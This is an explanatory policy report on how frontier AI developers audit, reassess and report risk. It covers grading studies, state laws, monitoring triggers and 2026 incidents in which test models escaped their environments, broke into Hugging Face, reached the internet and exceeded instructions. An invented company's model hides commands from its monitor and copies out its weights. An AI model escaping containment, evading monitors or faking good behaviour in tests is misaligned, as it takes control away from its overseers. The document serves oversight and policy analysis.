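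The auditors start with a register that rates each risk by likelihood and impact. They then trace how a risk could lead to harm and mark the points where the company could prevent it. For a cyberattack by a customer, these points include the test that should reveal the model's hacking ability, the classifier that should block dangerous answers, the monitoring of users, the response to incidents and the decision to release. Each of these can be audited.

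The chief audit executive uses this list to draw up a plan, usually for the next twelve months, and the board approves it. In the paper's invented example, the auditors spend 100 days on tests of cyber capabilities in the first quarter, 100 on classifiers in the second and 80 on incident response in the third. They examine whether each control would work as designed, then whether it works in practice. They might find, for example, that the company deleted conversation logs under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident. In their report, the auditors rate the problem, recommend a fix and name the person who must carry it out.

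An audit of governance alone is cheap because it consists mostly of interviews and reading documents, and its results stay valid for longer than those of a model test. But the auditor also has to examine the systems, or they may approve a well-run committee whose controls don't work. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit bureau that hackers breached in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities.

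This creates a security problem, because every person with access to model weights or training systems is another possible source of leaks. The paper suggests secure rooms and access that expires. If the auditors still can't see the technical evidence, they should give only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the usual "reasonable assurance", and explain what they could not check. Gomez and colleagues favor keeping the chief audit executive in-house and hiring outside specialists for particular audits, so that the most sensitive material can stay with employees. A company can also start with an outside firm, as the British bank Monzo did when it outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018. By 2024 it had brought most of the work in-house.

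Audits are seriously limited by how slow they are. Companies in other industries typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. An annual audit of a company's capability tests could therefore be three models out of date before the next one. Quick reviews of a single problem take six to eight weeks. Automated checks can run continuously, but they are better suited to access logs than to judgments about risk. More frequent audits also take up more of the safety staff's time, because staff have to answer the auditors' questions.

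Internal audit also does little for outsiders unless the company publishes the results. The auditors report to management and the board, and a board determined to release a model can do so whatever they report. Gomez and colleagues base their design on banking and other industries, not on evidence from an AI company that has tried it. Seven of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero for internal audit.

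### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine companies disclose about their safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven experts reviewed it.

Anthropic's framework names a Responsible Scaling Officer and provides for outsiders to review the company's risk reports and check whether it follows its procedures. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, far above the other companies. The median company scored zero. It is less clear what would make Anthropic pause. The company used to commit to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell behind, but version 3.0 of its framework replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending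 on what competitors do. One of the index's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on risk, but the company's leadership can overrule it. The index recommends removing that power. OpenAI's disclosure of this arrangement is still better than most, because readers know who makes the final decision. They would learn more if OpenAI also published how often its leaders had overruled the group, which none of the state laws requires.

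OpenAI was also the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external tests relate to internal use. It said that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI has since tightened its procedure, announcing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and before release.

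Google DeepMind updated its framework to cover misalignment and internal use. But the reviewers could not tell which body, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement, and they found no provision for internal or external audit. This is a worse gap in disclosure than OpenAI's override, because readers of the framework cannot tell whether DeepMind has a strong safety veto or none at all.

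Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed less, through the institute's survey or related documents such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The better policies offer several ways to report a concern, some of them anonymous, and cover matters specific to AI, such as violations of the safety framework. They are much weaker on how those concerns are handled, and even the leading companies scored at or near zero for their standards of investigation and quality control.

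Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, according to the reviewers, and xAI's names no decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body.

Companies revise these documents often, so anyone judging them now should put the same questions to the latest versions, including OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The institute's index uses 37 indicators in six areas, two of which directly concern governance. Institute staff gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. The experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area results.

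| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. The index gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in one place and C+ in another. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for their safety framework although neither has published one, because reviewers gave them some credit for signing general commitments and having safety teams. The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of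 superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded only the frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored twelve companies on each, giving quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

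These scores look harsher than the institute's grades mainly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. The researchers therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54% overall and 75% for governance. The median company scored 20% for governance, which was the largest gap among the four areas examined. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. If so, companies could fix much of their governance without waiting for new research.

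Both studies rank Anthropic first, but their results are not fully independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers set the grades.

Neither study can establish whether companies do what they write. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safeguards from one that discloses little. Stelling and colleagues list a similar limitation. They assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was.

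A company's conduct on whistleblowing can differ greatly from its policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a person from criticising it. Reviewers also found that conduct at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. They could see this because employees complained and the complaints became public. But if a company skips a weekly review of who can copy its model weights, there may be no complaint or news story. An absence of complaints is also hard to interpret. Reviewers disagreed about how to assess DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where they knew of no retaliation against whistleblowers but had little other evidence.

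### Redactions and false statements

All three state laws let developers redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

For example, Tarn may black out the names of the servers that hold its model weights and note that it did so for cybersecurity. It would have much more trouble justifying removing the sentence that names the person who approves releases. But no official has to approve redactions before publication, so a company can black out too much until someone challenges it. In Illinois, the auditor will see the unredacted versions starting in 2028.

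The laws also prohibit every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the prohibition also covers statements about how they implement and comply with their frameworks.

Neither prohibition applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim isn't protected. According to the California State Assembly, legislators added this exception while amending the bill and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exception is sensible because estimates of what a model can do often turn out to be wrong, and a company that risked a fine for every honest mistake would publish as little as possible.

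Whether the exception applies will depend largely on what the company knew. Suppose Tarn's chief executive tells reporters in June that security staff review access to the model weights every week, as the framework promises, but the reviews stopped in March. If a recent internal report wrongly stated that the reviews were still taking place, the exception probably covers the chief executive's statement. If internal audit told the board in April that they had stopped, Tarn would struggle to argue that the statement was reasonable. Tarn might also be penalized for missing the reviews, because the exception covers only what a company says about its framework, not a failure to follow it.

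## Keeping the threat analysis current between reports

Risk reports go out of date because companies train new versions of their models, give their agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) access to more systems, and learn from tests and accidents that some of their assumptions were wrong.

Little guidance exists on keeping the analysis current. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines each stage of risk management from planning to mitigation, but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the paper manageable. The EU Code and proposals from METR and from Delaney and colleagues offer more guidance.

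### From a threat to a trigger

The work starts with threat modelling, which means writing down step by step how a model could contribute to severe harm. A scenario such as "an agent in a hacking test gets out of the test network and breaks into another company's systems" is specific enough to monitor, unlike "cyber risk", because each part depends on something the developer can check.

Delaney and colleagues sort these conditions into means, motive and opportunity: whether the agent has the skill, whether it is inclined to go beyond its task, and whether the company's controls would let it do so. They expect arguments based on a lack of means to go out of date first, because models keep improving. A company that calls its model safe because the model is bad at hacking therefore has to test that skill often. Arguments based on a lack of opportunity are strongest when the company regularly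 attacks its own controls to test them.

The developer then needs a measurable indicator for each path. Under the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories define measurable capability tiers for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, sets one such tier at the point where a model can solve hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate.

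The value that triggers a new assessment should be lower than the tier, so that the company has time to strengthen its safeguards before the model reaches that tier. The Code requires a safety margin for this reason. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that turn out not to work.

Some triggers measure what goes into a model instead of what it can do. In 2025, Anthropic ran its full set of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Such a trigger is easy to apply, but a model with 3.5 times the effective compute and five months of fine-tuning would not have reached either threshold, however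 much better it had become at hacking. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026.

Tarn AI, the invented company from the previous sections, might fill in its list like this:

| Path to harm | Indicator | Value that triggers a reassessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uses the model to attack a power company | Length of hacking task the model solves half the time | Four hours of expert work (the tier is eight) | Chief risk officer |
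| An agent leaves a test network and breaks into another company | Attempts to reach the internet | Five blocked attempts in a week, or one success | Engineer on call can stop the run; chief risk officer approves a restart |
| An employee steals the weights of an unreleased model | Accounts that can copy the weights; unexplained copies | More than 30 accounts, or one unexplained copy | Head of security |

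Tarn counts blocked attempts because they show that agents are trying to escape, and the next attempt may succeed. This evidence comes from logs of everyday use, so a company that only runs capability tests would miss it.

Finally, the company records each decision, with the date, the evidence and the name of the person who made it. It should also record decisions to leave the analysis unchanged. If six blocked attempts all came from a broken software update, the chief risk officer may reasonably conclude that the analysis still holds, but an auditor can only judge that conclusion if someone wrote down the reason.

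Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them, so the record has to cover the advice, the decisions and the oversight. If a model reaches "High" capability, OpenAI doesn't release it until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

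### Calendar triggers and event triggers

A company can reassess its models on fixed dates or in response to events. Scheduled reassessments don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, and a regulator can easily tell when a company has missed a deadline. They also catch slow drift, where many small changes add up to a much riskier system. Event-triggered reassessments happen sooner, but they depend on the company recognising the event and admitting that it matters.

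The AI Office's Code uses both across a model's life:

- During development, the company runs quick, often automated tests at trigger points that it chooses and has to justify. They can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, or who and what the model has access to.
- Before release, it carries out a full assessment.
- After release, it monitors the model and repeats the full assessment if something materially undermines the case for the model's safety, or otherwise after six months, with the exceptions described earlier.

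The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or expects that it soon won't, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary.

Signatories must also state in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. This may be the Code's most useful requirement for keeping an analysis current, because the company must write its event triggers before it has a reason to avoid them. Tarn could write, "This conclusion no longer holds if an agent reaches the internet from a test network." After such an event, Tarn could hardly argue that its report was still valid. The Code also counts near misses as grounds for an update, whereas the state laws mostly require actual harm before an event is reportable.

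The Code is weaker on speed. A company must finish an update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, and then has five business days to give it to the AI Office. Delaney and colleagues propose a firm limit of 14 days for reports on internal use. They have the developer ask three questions:

1. Is the system riskier than anything the company has released? It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If not, no new report is necessary beyond the legal minimum.
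2. Has the risk from means, motive or opportunity increased since the last report, or has a serious and unforeseen incident occurred? If so, the regulator gets an update within 14 days, covering either the whole argument or only the part that changed.
3. Have three months passed? If so, the regulator gets a report anyway.

They don't think a single new tool is enough to bring an already assessed system into scope. METR's template, by contrast, calls for a quick test before the model receives new tools, before new teams get access, before it runs significant internal operations, after each phase of post-training and at each doubling of effective compute. The two proposals are compatible because METR's list determines when the company tests, and the three questions determine when it reports. A company that tested only when it had to report would learn too late that a tool it considered minor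 had made a big difference.

Sometimes a company learns that its evidence about an unchanged model was worse than it thought. Delaney and colleagues mention at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. The incidents affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training may teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning, so a company that relies on reading that reasoning to catch misbehavior would have to revisit its conclusions.

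Companies also differ in which models they assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies its assessment process to released models. It includes internal models only "in some cases", in relation to the risk that a model circumvents oversight. As worded, this leaves out the risk that an employee misuses an unreleased model.

### Monitoring after release

Millions of users will try things that no tester thought of, so a release produces a lot of new evidence. The AI Office's Code lists ways to collect it, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the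 model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed.

If customers use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can examine logs and cut off an attacker. Once people can download the weights, the developer has to rely on what they report or publish, and it can't withdraw the copies. A developer that plans to publish its weights should therefore leave a wider safety margin before release.

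### How old the facts become

Tarn must send the states its first summary on internal use on 1 May 2027 and the next on 1 August. Suppose its staff need a month to check and write each summary, so the first one covers events up to 1 April. Its facts are one month old when it arrives and four months old by 31 July, when the regulator still has nothing newer. If Tarn starts letting its agents launch training runs on 2 April, the regulator may first read about it on 1 August.

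The maximum age of the facts is the interval between reports plus the time it takes to prepare one:

3 months + 1 month = 4 months

Over the quarter, the average age is 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 months. For a report every six months with the same preparation time, the maximum age is seven months and the average is four.

AI can change a great deal in that time. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours. The estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Just before a new report came out, someone relying on a six-monthly report could have had facts from seven months earlier, and so believed that the agents succeeded half as often as they really did. With quarterly reports the error would be smaller, because the facts would be four months old. They would have shown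 a success rate of 33% if the improvement was steady, at about 3.3 percentage points a month.

This is one company's estimate for one type of work, and the mix of tasks may have changed as staff learned what to delegate. Progress is also uneven, so a report can become outdated in a day if the company starts using a much stronger model.

That happened with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. The February risk report did not cover the model, and the next regular report was not due until May at the earliest. Anthropic wrote its separate analysis before that report was due.

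Anthropic was better informed than the public during those six weeks. Before internal use began, it carried out a 24-hour review, which included checks for whether the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities. Under the proposal by Delaney and colleagues, it would also have had to send regulators an updated analysis within 14 days. Counting from the start of internal use, the deadline would have been 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

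### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, models from several developers got out of their test or training environments and reached outside systems. Anthropic, which disclosed four such cases, raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August. OpenAI's response is the best documented and shows how event triggers work during real incidents.

The first OpenAI case became public in July. During internal cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls that should have isolated them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

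| 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models in a test had broken into Hugging Face's systems | Paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before restarting it |
| 7 August | Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking ability | Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools |
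| By 18 August | Its safeguards needed to be stronger for models like Astra | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold | Required stronger safeguards for it |
| 20 September | An agent in training had reached the live internet | Stopped the run, then paused other work on its most capable models |

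According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began in August to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. It had previously focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

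OpenAI handled the capability trigger well. It added monitoring when it had preliminary evidence that Astra might be critical, 25 days before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed it. By then the company believed that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find and exploit new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, staff could have used the model with tools for more than three weeks without the extra monitoring.

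The new safeguards still failed in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, rested on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but the second assumption seems to have been right, since monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). However, the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. If this alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff missed the limit by two hours.

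A threat analysis that lists only the chance of detection is incomplete, because a person or system also has to stop the model, and the company has to test that step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and that the strongest models continually test the containment.

OpenAI decided to pause its other work some time after it stopped the affected run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI made the decision hours after a disclosure on Friday, 25 September, but in its November account OpenAI wrote that the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. The company may be counting from the day it stopped the first run. If so, similar runs may have continued for up to five days with the same gap in their network restrictions.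 Outsiders can't determine whether this happened without the decision log.

The condition for ending the pause was fairly clear. OpenAI had to verify that it had closed the gap and carry out further attacks on its own system. It also said it expected to pause again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the second pause to the failure of the security upgrades that followed the Hugging Face attack. A reassessment that fixes the problem behind one incident can easily miss the next problem, which is a reason to redo the whole threat model and not only the part that failed.

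On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, so each run would trigger its own documentation. OpenAI described safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power as a goal, so the safety case that failed a week earlier was probably much less thorough.

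Outsiders learned of some events late. The disclosure on 25 September concerned incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI warned the agencies, and Condon reports no sign that the agents had obtained nonpublic information. In October, the leaders of the US government's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan reports that one of them, Emil Michael, will build a reporting system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, though the task force discussed no new rules at its first meeting.

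### Does constant reassessment waste safety staff's time?

Safety teams are small compared with the number of changes a developer makes. If every new tool and version requires an assessment, staff may copy last month's text and change the date. They would have less time for difficult experiments, and readers would struggle to find an important update among dozens of routine ones. Monitoring also adds to computing costs. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it monitors. The company also says that its new security standards have been very costly and have delayed research.

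Event triggers can add little work for staff if the company separates quick tests from full analyses. Suppose Tarn makes 40 changes to its internal models in a quarter: 36 new tools, three rounds of post-training and one expansion to a new team. Under METR's template, all 40 call for a quick test, but a computer can run most of these. If only one round of post-training makes the model substantially better at hacking, Tarn's staff write one targeted update and one quarterly report. Delaney and colleagues would let staff cite expensive studies that are still valid instead of repeating them, and largely reaffirm the previous analysis if little has changed. The Code also lets companies reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

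This answers most of the objection about workload, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides that a change is minor, and that person may be under pressure to avoid delaying a release. Numerical triggers help, since a result of four hours is harder to explain away if the company has already set its trigger at four hours. Internal audit could also properly test a random sample of the changes that staff called minor. If several turn out to have mattered, the company has set its triggers too high.

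## Writing the risk report

Test scores describe a model, but whoever writes a risk report also has to estimate how likely the model is to contribute to severe harm, given what it can do, how it tends to behave and what safeguards the company has in place.

Anthropic's results for Model 2, the internal model it doesn't plan to release, show why a risk report needs more than capability scores. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. But its score on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers suggests a larger advance, at 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Neither score measures how dangerous the model is, because that also depends on whether it would misuse its abilities and whether anyone would notice.

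### How the argument fits together

The authors should begin with a conclusion that could turn out to be wrong, such as "The risk that this model sabotages our safety research in the next six months is low." They then have to:

1. describe the harm and the steps that would lead to it;
2. show what the model can do at each step, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities;
3. show how it behaves, both in tests and in everyday use;
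4. describe the safeguards and the results of attempts to defeat them;
5. explain what could still go wrong;
6. say how sure they are and what would change their minds.

This is a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI now wants for its training runs. Delaney and colleagues want it to lay out the reasoning clearly enough for someone else to challenge, though they don't expect it to prove that a model is safe.

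The strength of the argument depends on how its parts connect. If a conclusion needs four independent claims to be true, and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 0.9^4, or about 66%. If harm requires three independent failures, each with a 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1^3, or 0.1%, so the argument that harm is unlikely is much stronger.

But failures are often connected. A model that is good at hiding its intentions could pass behavioral tests and evade monitoring. If those two failures always occur together, the risk rises from 0.1% to 1%. Authors who multiply small probabilities therefore have to explain why one cause couldn't defeat several safeguards at once.

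### The institute's standard

Delaney and colleagues wrote their standard in April 2026 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They designed it for reports on internal use under the California, New York and EU rules. A developer following the standard presents evidence on means, motive and opportunity for both misbehaving models and rogue insiders.

| | Model misbehaves on its own | Insider misuses or steals the model |
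|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on hard benchmarks; share of real engineering tasks it completes in the company's own code; ability to hack, persuade, recognise tests and hide its reasoning | How much more it helps with weapons or hacking than public models do; how easily staff can get around its refusals |
| Motive | Behavior when it seems to be unwatched; cheating on tasks; signs of deception in its internal workings; misbehavior in everyday use | Background checks; breaches of security rules; number of staff flagged as a concern |
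| Opportunity | What it can do without approval; how much of its code goes into use without human review; how often monitors catch planted violations | Number of people with each kind of access; logging; actions that need two people's approval; security tests that simulate a rogue employee |
| Readers | Regulators, with a summary for the public | Mainly regulators, in a separate confidential annex |

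Several of these indicators are hard to misrepresent. For example, the developer reports how much computing power it uses for experiments that models designed and coded, compared with experiments by people. It also compares the cost of running models for AI research with researchers' salaries. A company could choose a benchmark on which its model does badly, but it would have more trouble disguising where it spends its money.

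Evidence on motive is the weakest, because models sometimes fake good behavior. Delaney and colleagues recommend honeypots, tests that give a model what looks like an unmonitored chance to act against its developer. They also set a deliberately low threshold for listing misbehavior seen in everyday use. If another company's model behaves very badly, the developer should explain why it doesn't expect the same from its own. Under this standard, every developer would have had to address the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

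Testers can measure opportunity by giving a model a harmful goal and seeing whether it gets past the whole set of safeguards. They can also deliberately train a misaligned model and check whether the safeguards detect it. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because very capable models with wide access will have the means and the opportunity.

Under the standard, authors should also present the strongest arguments against their own conclusion and explain any evidence they left out, since readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. In its report on GPT-5, for example, METR explained that certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act autonomously. A technical annex should contain the prompts, tools and scoring rules.

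The standard's weakness is that it judges acceptability by comparison, so a developer has to argue that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. If a competitor releases a dangerous model, this added risk falls even though the developer's own model is as dangerous as before. Developers should therefore also report the absolute risk. The standard also sets no thresholds for acceptable risk, so two companies could fill it in completely, with the same numbers, and reach opposite conclusions.

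### Anthropic's reports from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic began with a pilot risk report by Bowman and colleagues, which covered only misalignment. Anthropic published it on 28 October 2025 but based it largely on evidence up to 20 August, so most of the evidence was at least 69 days old at publication (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's policy required a written case about misalignment once a model could automate a certain amount of AI research. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that ruling it out took more subjective judgment than the company liked. It had therefore promised to write a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 followed on 10 February 2026.

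Two weeks later, a new version of the policy made company-wide risk reports a regular duty. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* was the first, and gave a rating for each of four dangers:

- Sabotage by AI models: "very low but not negligible".
- Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously: "very low".
- Known types of chemical and biological weapons: "very low but not negligible".
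- Novel chemical and biological weapons: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

Each chapter covers the threat, the models' abilities, the safeguards, the rating and the company's plans, in that order. Anthropic rates both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk there would be if the whole industry had similar models and practices. If the added risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it.

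The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover all released models, but it must cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. A model that does large-scale research fully autonomously always meets this condition. The report wouldn't have to cover an internal model that was dangerous only because an employee could use it to design a weapon.

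Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of such an internal model, unless it has already published one on a comparably risky model. The period begins when the company decides that the model is riskier, not when staff start using it, so a slow decision delays the analysis. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is an example of a report on a single model, Mythos Preview.

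The ratings for misalignment or sabotage have risen over time:

| Published | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Very low but not negligible |
| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 14 August 2026 | Mythos 5, Model 2 and others | Low |

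These ratings don't all measure the same thing. In February, Anthropic counted harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as part of the sabotage threat. Mowshowitz writes that the August chapter, now called "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", leaves out such mistakes. If so, the rating rose even though the category had become narrower.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its misalignment chapter on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the list of threats is sufficient. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that shows up widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, it considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm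 the safeguards would fail to prevent. The claims alone would support a risk rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it was less certain than before.

Anthropic analyses eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. Mowshowitz doesn't accept that this list is sufficient, because being ready for eight dangers Anthropic thought of is weak evidence that it is ready for one it didn't. This is a fair objection to any safety case, and the events of 2026 support it, since the models that broke into outside systems during tests mostly weren't following any of these elaborate plans.

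The report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised the concern that training may teach models to do well on the company's alignment tests without making them safer. Such criticism can be useful whoever writes it, but approval from Claude would be much less useful, because the chapter is supposed to establish that Claude is trustworthy.

The other August ratings are harder to compare. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), rates the risk from automated research as "low" and calls this unchanged, but the February table rates it as "very low". If the commentary is right about August, this risk also rose. The risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons rose too, but no higher than "low".

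The August report had a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days before publication. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four test incidents. It could cite recent cybersecurity incidents in the report because the policy allows newer information, though the policy doesn't guarantee that such information is complete. Anthropic was still analysing what had happened when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. It had therefore settled on "low" before it fully understood the events that led it to raise the rating.

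Developers shouldn't copy one of these ratings into a state filing, because the state laws have a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk than Anthropic does. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Mowshowitz also points out that cyberattacks are on California's list but aren't among Anthropic's core threats. Anthropic says it deals with such legal requirements in separate documents.

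OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish a regular report that rates the risk from all their models together. OpenAI publishes system cards for new models and separate accounts of its incidents, monitoring and research automation. These can come out faster than a 186-page report, but readers have to combine them to judge the overall risk. Google DeepMind's framework describes safeguards for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, but it doesn't estimate how large that risk is now.

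### A one-page summary for the states

The state laws don't prescribe a format for the summaries on internal use. The first summary from Tarn AI, an invented company, is due on 1 May 2027 and covers its new model, T-1, up to 1 April.

| Item | Tarn's summary |
|---|---|
| Model and use | T-1, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. 45 employees use it to write code and run experiments. It can't start training runs. |
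| Conclusion | The risk that T-1 copies itself to an outside server and contributes to a catastrophe, as the law defines it, is low. We estimate 1 in 5,000 over the next three months, but it could be as high as 1 in 100. |
| Means | T-1 solves half of the hacking tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. Some public models do better. |
| Motive | In 400 tests where T-1 seemed to be unwatched, it broke a rule in 3. In 124 of the 400, it wrote that it might be in a test. |
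| Opportunity | Our monitor caught 188 of 200 planted violations and raised false alarms in 2% of ordinary sessions. After we tightened the network, we told T-1 to try to send out its weights. It failed in all 300 attempts. |
| Incident | On 10 March we discovered that T-1 had hidden commands from the monitor and copied its weights to an outside server. We deleted the copy, closed the route and reported the incident on 13 March. |
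| Insiders | Low. The evidence is in the confidential annex. |
| Best argument against our conclusion | T-1 has already escaped once, by a route that our tests had missed. |
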